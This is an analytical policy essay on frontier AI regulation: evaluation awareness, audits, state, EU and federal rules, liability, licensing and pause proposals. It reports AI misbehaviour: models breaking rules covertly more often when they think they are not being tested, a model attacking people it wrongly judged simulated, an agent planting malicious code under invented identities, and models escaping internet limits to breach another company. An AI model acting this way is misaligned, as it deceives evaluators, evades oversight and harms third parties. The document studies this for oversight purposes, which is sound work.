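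Evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot when it suspects it is being tested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises experiments on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing signs that a model thought it was being tested raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A regulator that tolerated a rate of up to 15% would have approved the model at 13.2% and rejected it at 24.2%.

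A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI security test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

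Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of a test into words, so reading a model's reasoning will not catch every case. Anthropic now uses tools that examine a model's internal workings. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for not estimating how much those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without such an estimate. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would share the same flaw.

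### How a drug trial is easier

A drug on sale has the same active compound as the one tested in the trial, but AI developers keep adjusting a model and the software around it, and users keep finding new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true.

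Random assignment lets a drug trial separate the drug's effects from other causes. Researchers can use a similar method to test whether an AI model helps people do dangerous tasks. They randomly give some volunteers access to the model, then compare how well those with and without access do on a harmless substitute task. But this method can't be used for a catastrophe that would affect a whole country, because there would be no control group.

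Drug trials have endpoints that doctors can count, such as deaths or heart attacks. Whether an AI model's answer brought someone closer to making a weapon is a matter of judgement. In Clymer and colleagues' example, graders have to score each answer's helpfulness between 0 and 1.

The harm from a bad drug mostly falls on the people who take it, and trial participants have agreed to the risk. Testing an AI model can put people outside the test at risk without their consent. In AISI's security tests, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A human rejected the code. In 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed limits on their internet access during internal testing and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

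Developers have some advantages over drug makers. They can run the same model millions of times, while a drug trial with 3 million patients would be infeasible. They can also put the model in the same situation twice with one detail changed, and inspect its internal workings. These advantages help most with common failures and ordinary users, and least with rare catastrophes.

### Why proof need not mean certainty

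John Hathcock's complaint that proof of safety is an "impossible demand" for new foods applies more strongly to frontier models, because nobody can test every input or foresee every use. No study could satisfy a law that required literal proof of safety, so such a law would amount to a ban.

The usual reply is that the law can require a stated level of evidence, as drug law does. Li and colleagues' procedure needs only two figures, the tolerated chance of a new kind of failure and the tolerated chance that the bound on it is wrong. For example, a regulator could require 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 10,000 will produce a new kind of serious failure. Under the method's assumptions, a developer could meet that standard with about 30,000 sessions without any serious failure.

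The standard has to be achievable with existing methods. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible; the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. A law that required the fourth level today would be a ban in practice, unlike a law that required the second.

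This answers the objection for moderate harms, but less well for catastrophes. If a harm would be a million times larger than the benefit, the break-even probability is about one in a million, and the developer cannot show that the probability of harm from its model is below that figure if its test runs are not independent. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence than a harm of that size warrants, or keep the model off the market until testing improves.

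A developer can always meet a vague standard. After the security incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (model behaviour its developers did not intend) to "low rather than very low", and released Claude Fable 5.1. The change was candid, but neither "low" nor "very low" is a number that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

### Who checks, and what they can see

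Outside evaluators mostly test a model through an API, which lets them send it requests and read its replies. They usually cannot see how the developer trained the model, what it does inside the company or how well the internal monitors work. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 through an API, without payment. It also drew on a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and some other information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

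Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, points out that access is largely voluntary. In September, after the security incident, eWeek reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant deeper access through private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of results. Under these arrangements, the developer bears some of the burden of production but largely decides which evidence outsiders see.

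Evaluators have recently begun working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

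Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis. By November, Apollo Research had announced a first pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would notice an agent that had escaped control. Each claim could become an independently checked part of a safety case.

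Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and unresolved concerns would go to the board or an independent oversight body. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site under legal powers. AI evaluators mostly rely on contracts and promises, though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use independent evaluators, and Illinois requires large developers to commission an outside audit every year.

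## Release rules for frontier AI and who must prove what

In the United States and the European Union, a developer can legally release a frontier model without anyone's approval. Most of the rules require developers to publish safety plans, describe their tests and report accidents. The developer therefore carries part of the burden of production, but a government that wants to stop a release still has to make the case against it. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress published two bills that would change this. By then, federal officials were already reviewing new models under an arrangement that no statute requires.

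### Plans, reports and fines

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

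No state official reviews the model beforehand, so a slow agency can't delay its release. The developer also writes its own standard in its framework, and can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

California nearly adopted its own standard in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 53 APCP analysis*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". In November 2026 his administration recommended baseline safety standards set by the state, so California may return to the idea. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI rules well beyond its borders.

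New York followed a similar path. The first version of its RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach, with a shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has added a yearly outside audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

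The definition of an incident limits what officials learn. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws generally count a loss of control only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A model that broke out of a test without causing such harm might not count, though the laws do cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

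### Europe's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk uses separately. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them. A provider that uses more than 10^25 operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must assess and reduce the model's risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof on that one question, so the presumption stands if its arguments are too weak.

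Developers may release a model without the Commission's consent, so it is up to the Commission to act on safety. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, fine a provider or order a model's withdrawal. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Officials sometimes also depend on developers' cooperation. On 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, which had launched in April.

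The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, look more like approval. Before selling such a system, the seller must have it checked against requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, sign a declaration and register it. In most cases the seller does the checking itself, so the requirement resembles registration under REACH more than a drug review.

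Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind. Until then, sellers can keep selling systems that have not passed the checks, so the people the software judges bear the risk of the delay.

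### Federal review without a statute

A 2023 order by President Biden required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies choose whether to submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already signed testing agreements in May with the federal testing centre, CAISI, and may give it versions with reduced safeguards (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026).

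According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduced a CNBC report, the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

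Officials finished the testing framework in August, but CBS News reported in September that they had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments.

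A secret standard, much like India's condition for lifting its moratorium on Bt brinjal, leaves a developer unable to tell in advance what evidence will be enough. The developer's rivals cannot tell whether officials treated them equally. A developer also cannot easily appeal, because an official who asks it to wait has not formally refused anything. A company that sells to federal agencies, or hopes to, has good reason to comply with a request it could legally ignore.

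The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its own offices. An approval is less trustworthy if a political office can influence both the test and the release.

On 29 September 2026 AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists six companies that agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before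 anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The accord does not make release depend on an audit. A company that breaks its commitments faces embarrassment and perhaps official displeasure, but no fine.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has considered a moratorium on AI rules instead of on the technology. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year halt on most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the halt would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". A 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, combined narrower limits on state laws with some federal oversight. The institute opposed that draft too, but thought a version with still narrower limits and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

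None of the three main AI bills now before Congress overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the closest to permit-until-harm. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on private verifiers. The July version, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires every developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a framework and commission an annual audit. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also face an assessment by a government-licensed verifier. Verifiers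 have a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them, because a verifier can lose its licence if a model it passed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored.

The July text also gives the verifier a standard close to the break-even rule. Protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a safe model would bring $100 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the rule allows about a 1% chance of catastrophe. Applied one model at a time, it can allow a large total risk. Twenty such models a year, each with an independent 1% chance, would together have an 18% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

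Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing regime. Private verifiers would assess advanced models, but a developer could not release one until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. A statutory licence, however, usually comes with published rules and a right of appeal, which the current practice lacks.

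The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used inside or outside the company. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also covers limits on how fast capabilities grow. Maloy said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". That would put a burden of production on developers, whereas the power to block requires the Secretary to act. If the evaluators fall behind, the outcome depends on whether a model must wait for its test or may go ahead until the Secretary objects.

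Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the standards would first apply in September 2028. Until then, the government could only issue emergency halting orders, a power it would have almost immediately, and it would itself have to show the danger. The definition of an emergency therefore matters, but Bureau of AI's blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the current proposals leave it undefined. The July FRONTIER text defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", without specifying how much evidence an official needs before shutting down a model.

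An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have required tests without setting a pass mark. Its federal testing programme would have given Congress data for later decisions. This design suits legislators who don't yet know what standard to choose, because developers would have to produce evidence before anyone decided how much was enough.

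### Free release and strict liability

Lawmakers could instead let developers release models freely and make them pay for the harm. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the person only has to show that the model caused the injury. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed a bill in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

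Under liability rules alone, developers can release a model without waiting for a regulator to review it. Expecting to pay for accidents also gives them a reason to test beyond any official checklist. Their records of what the model did can make harm easier to trace than a cancer caused by asbestos 30 years earlier.

Ordinary liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a harm larger than it could pay for. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which the developer could never pay in full. The expected loss is $1 billion. The model also has a 10% chance of causing a related accident that costs $10 million, so ordinary damages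 for that accident give the developer an expected cost of only $1 million. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost rises by $1 billion, matching the risk that the developer would otherwise ignore.

This works only if smaller accidents tend to come before the disaster, and if a court can estimate the probability of something that has not happened. With a novel pathogen, there might be no smaller accidents first. Even a perfect estimate would not help if the developer could not pay $10 billion. Weil therefore also proposes compulsory insurance. If developers had to buy cover before release, insurers could block a release by refusing to sell it, and would in effect be running an approval regime.

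| Rule or proposal | Who acts first | Standard | If officials are late or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (proposed) | Injured person sues after release | The model caused the harm | Release goes ahead |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer publishes a plan | The developer's own | Release goes ahead |
| White House accord | Company hires an auditor | Due by 31 January 2027 | Release goes ahead |
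| EU, general-purpose models | Developer notifies and assesses | Systemic risks assessed and reduced | Release goes ahead |
| EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | Seller checks its own system | Requirements in the Act | Sale usually goes ahead |
| US order of June 2026 | Developer chooses to submit | Unpublished | Release is legal, but companies may wait |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer publishes, verifier assesses | No binding federal standard | Release goes ahead unless blocked |
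| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test | Set by government | Secretary must act to block |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developer seeks approval | Conditions of the licence | No release |

### Borrowing from drug approval

The MONITOR Act is the closest of these to the 1962 drug law. The idea once had industry support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

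Requiring approval before release has several advantages over later enforcement. A developer that cannot yet sell its model has a strong reason to finish the tests, whereas one that is already selling it gains from delay, as the makers of pre-1962 drugs did. The regulator sees the evidence while it can still withhold approval. Enforcement is also easier, since inspectors need only check for a licence. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can also monitor how they use it and block uses that the licence does not cover, whereas a drug company cannot stop a doctor from prescribing off-label.

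In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They find that it fits frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, many possible harms are unknown, harm can spread beyond the buyer, and many parties share the work of building and running the system.

Licensing frontier AI requires deciding what a licence covers. A drug licence covers a compound, a dose and a list of uses. An AI company could apply for a licence for the underlying model, the chatbot built on it, or the same model with new tools. Developers would postpone security fixes if every change needed a new licence, but without any such requirement a company could win approval for a weak version and then improve it. The July FRONTIER text counts new training and major new features towards a "substantial modification"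 and leaves officials to decide what qualifies. That is sensible, but much of the regulator's work would then be deciding what counts as new.

A deeper problem is that the harms are uncertain. Drug reviewers know in advance what a successful trial looks like, but an AI model may pass a regulator's fixed set of tests and then fail in a way nobody thought of. Carpenter and Ezell propose learning first from weaker forms of regulation and from better evaluation methods. Supporters of licensing reply that drug regulators did not have modern trial methods in 1938 either, and that companies developed better evidence partly because the law demanded it. That is fair, though a drug agency that made a mistake while learning could usually withdraw the drug.

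A finished AI product involves many companies, including cloud providers and those that adapt or sell the model. Licensing only the original developer does little about a customer who removes the model's safeguards, but licensing everyone in the supply chain would bring thousands of small businesses into a system meant for a handful of laboratories.

In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador argues that requiring approval is feasible if it covers only the largest projects. Under his scheme, a developer needs permission for large-scale training and again for deployment, and monitoring continues afterwards. He lists five obstacles: developers who deploy without permission, requirements that are hard to specify, unreliable tests, the need to exempt safe models early, and the cost of the process. Money and staff can reduce several of these. Unreliable tests are harder to fix, and they matter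 because the decision to grant a licence depends on their results.

China already requires something like a licence. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public there have generally had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. The technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of 90% on sampled answers, so a company can tell when it has complied. Much of the standard concerns forbidden political content, so it is evidence that a government can require chatbots to pass a test before release, but not that such tests can detect catastrophic risks.

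### Slow reviews and small developers

Companies most readily object to the delay. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in ten months, and an AI company may have replaced its model by then. Review time depends partly on the size of the agency, and drug reviews became faster after fees paid for more reviewers.

Suppose five developers each release a new model or major upgrade every two months, making 30 a year, and one team needs six weeks for each review. Two teams can review about 17 a year, leaving 13 unreviewed. Under a strict approval rule, those 13 stay off the market, including the safe ones. If a late review counts as approval, all 13 are released, including any dangerous ones. Two more teams would be enough to review all 30.

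A June 2026 proposal for mandatory federal testing did not let the evaluator block a release, and it let a developer go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised this approach. The testing requirement would hold only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to meet its deadlines, and a developer would have little reason to answer the evaluator's questions quickly. A compromise could count time toward the deadline only when the developer's file is complete, which is in effect how Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide.

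Requiring approval can also protect the companies best able to pay for it. If a review costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 40% to that of a $50 million one. Legislators can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds do, but spending and computing power are only rough guides to danger. The July text lets officials raise the 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing power, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

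Secrecy makes this worse. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories objected to the unpublished federal framework, and that critics feared the government was quietly choosing who would get a head start. Publishing the standard would take little effort and address most of that complaint, because a company with a small staff can prepare for a known test but cannot easily send lobbyists to find out what the test is.

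Supporters of binding rules also fear that companies will influence regulators. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups and individuals asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set the standards, with independent evaluation before both internal and external use. Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block releases.

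### Models that cannot be recalled

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify it. An approval regime is harder on these open-weight models than on hosted ones, even if it applies the same standard to both.

It is harder to make a safety case for an open-weight model because users can remove its safeguards. In the worked safety case from Clymer and colleagues, a hosted assistant could go on sale because its safeguards took six months to get past. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop its safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to one of Meta's models for less than $200. Refusals and account bans therefore add almost nothing to the safety case for an open-weight model. Its developer would have to show that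 the model lacks the dangerous ability, which gets harder as models improve. Past some level of ability, a seemingly neutral rule would in effect ban open weights.

Ending open-weight releases would be a real loss. Researchers use open-weight models to study how AI works, and businesses use them to keep their data in-house or avoid depending on one supplier. But a company cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, whereas it can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous. Waiting therefore has a higher option value for open weights, so it makes sense to release the hosted model first rather than refuse publication permanently. A developer could offer the model on its own servers for a year, see how people misuse it, and then apply to publish the weights. The July FRONTIER text is a step in this direction, since it lists the release of weights among the changes that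 may require a new risk assessment.

Foreign models weaken the case for strict release rules. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights that Americans can download, and an American licence does not bind them. If a foreign open model already gives a user the same dangerous help, blocking an American one prevents little extra harm. But two companies could each use the other's model as an excuse to release something dangerous. In the July text, help that a user could get from ordinary public sources does not count as a catastrophic risk, but help available only from another AI model still does. This rules out the excuse, but sometimes restricts a model that adds no danger.

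### Danger before release

Rules triggered by a model's release do not cover the period before it. Nolan reported that by August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during safety testing. Requiring a licence to release would not have prevented these breaches, because the models were still inside the companies or in tests. Companies also use their best models internally, often for AI research, before releasing them to customers.

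SB 53 partly covers this period by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The July FRONTIER text requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, but leaves the decision to the developer. The SAFE draft goes furthest because it would have government evaluators test a model before the company's own staff could use it.

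Developers object that a government permit for internal use would regulate research, and that officials would see trade secrets. The concern about secrets is manageable, since drug reviewers see secret formulas every day. The concern about research is stronger, because somebody has to run a model to test it, so an evaluator cannot demand full proof before any use. Drug law handles the same problem in stages, letting small early trials start unless the FDA objects and requiring much stronger evidence before sale. An AI developer could likewise run a new model in a sealed environment after giving notice, then let a small team use it, and need explicit consent only before connecting it to the internet or to the company's main systems. This approach depends on the environment actually being sealed, and in the 2026 breaches at Anthropic's supplier, everyone had believed the test environment was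 closed.

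## Pausing the development of frontier AI

Some scientists, legislators and companies propose halting the development of frontier models because a model can do harm before its release. During development there is no finished product to examine, so the drafters of a halt must define in advance which models nobody may train and work out how outsiders could tell that a company was training one.

### What the proposals would stop

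In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted developers and independent experts to spend the time writing shared protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause.

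No company paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. The signatories had not explained how to tell whether a half-trained model would be more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI, the leading developer, said that it was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, so it could have complied without changing what it was doing.

In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. This would put the burden of proof on developers. As with India's moratorium on Bt brinjal, though, nobody has said who would decide that scientists and the public were satisfied.

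The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Countries that joined would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and monitor any cluster of more than 16 high-end chips. They would also restrict research into better training methods.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the ban would be permanent. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their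 own functions. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules. Official delays would therefore prolong the pause, as they did with the 2025 suspension of virus research.

Hashim and colleagues reported that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. This resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo modelled, and it would require officials to measure that growth. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a voluntary version in which companies would agree not to go beyond a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone.

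| Proposal | What nobody may do | Who is covered | What ends the halt | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Train a system more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months, and shared protocols | Companies, then governments |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Develop superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Train with over 10^24 operations | Member countries | Members' decision | Governments and a joint inspection body |
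| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Build superintelligence or its precursors, or (for now) other advanced AI | US developers | Ban: nothing. Pause: the new department's rules | New federal department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Increase capabilities faster than allowed | US developers | Government's decision | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's common limits | Go beyond an agreed score | Companies that sign | A milestone in monitoring AI | None named |

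### One company's promise to stop

Some companies have promised to halt development at stated danger levels. Twenty had signed safety commitments first agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy on severe risks, and eight of those policies included conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the danger could not be mitigated. OpenAI required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reached its "Critical" level. Each company decides whether its own model has reached the threshold.

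Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it became able to build them before it could meet its own safety requirements. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rogue state being on the verge of causing a catastrophe.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a wider exception. If another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model that needed its stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer had to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders.

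In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it would delay development alone only if it had a significant lead over its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The new promise is harder for outsiders to check than the 2023 one, which came with a list of required safeguards, because it depends on the company's opinion of its own lead.

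Anthropic moved back towards restraint in the autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down, which he distinguished from halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment instead.

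A six-week pause sets a company back in this industry. But Anthropic already had an unreleased model that scored well above its best product, so it could keep supplying customers with improvements in the meantime. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company winning the race should not set its pace.

### Why a trigger has to be measurable

A company has to know before it starts training whether a halt applies to it, and an inspector has to reach the same answer. The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill would not meet this requirement, because neither could use a number to settle whether the bill covers a model. Models can already deceive people in some tests, as the experiments on covert rule-breaking showed, so an official who read the bill literally could ban existing products, while a company could argue that its model deceives only when told to.

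The number of operations used in training is a much better trigger in this respect. A developer plans it months ahead, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. It was also a fair proxy for a model's ability while companies improved their models mainly by scaling up training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers around the world were assuming this would continue just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers.

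Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows how badly the assumption can fail. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold California and New York use to define a frontier model. Many took considerably fewer. The count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong.

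IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said regulation had not covered the Hugging Face incident because it relied on this threshold. Since June the company has asked legislators to use 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

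A lower threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. Legislators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each time the rules would cover more universities and small companies.

### Measuring the model instead

OpenAI's proposal relies on a different number, which comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as intended.

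In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, so developers should use loss (or perplexity, another form of the same measure) to compare models and set shared standards. A developer can measure loss before the riskier second stage of training starts. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

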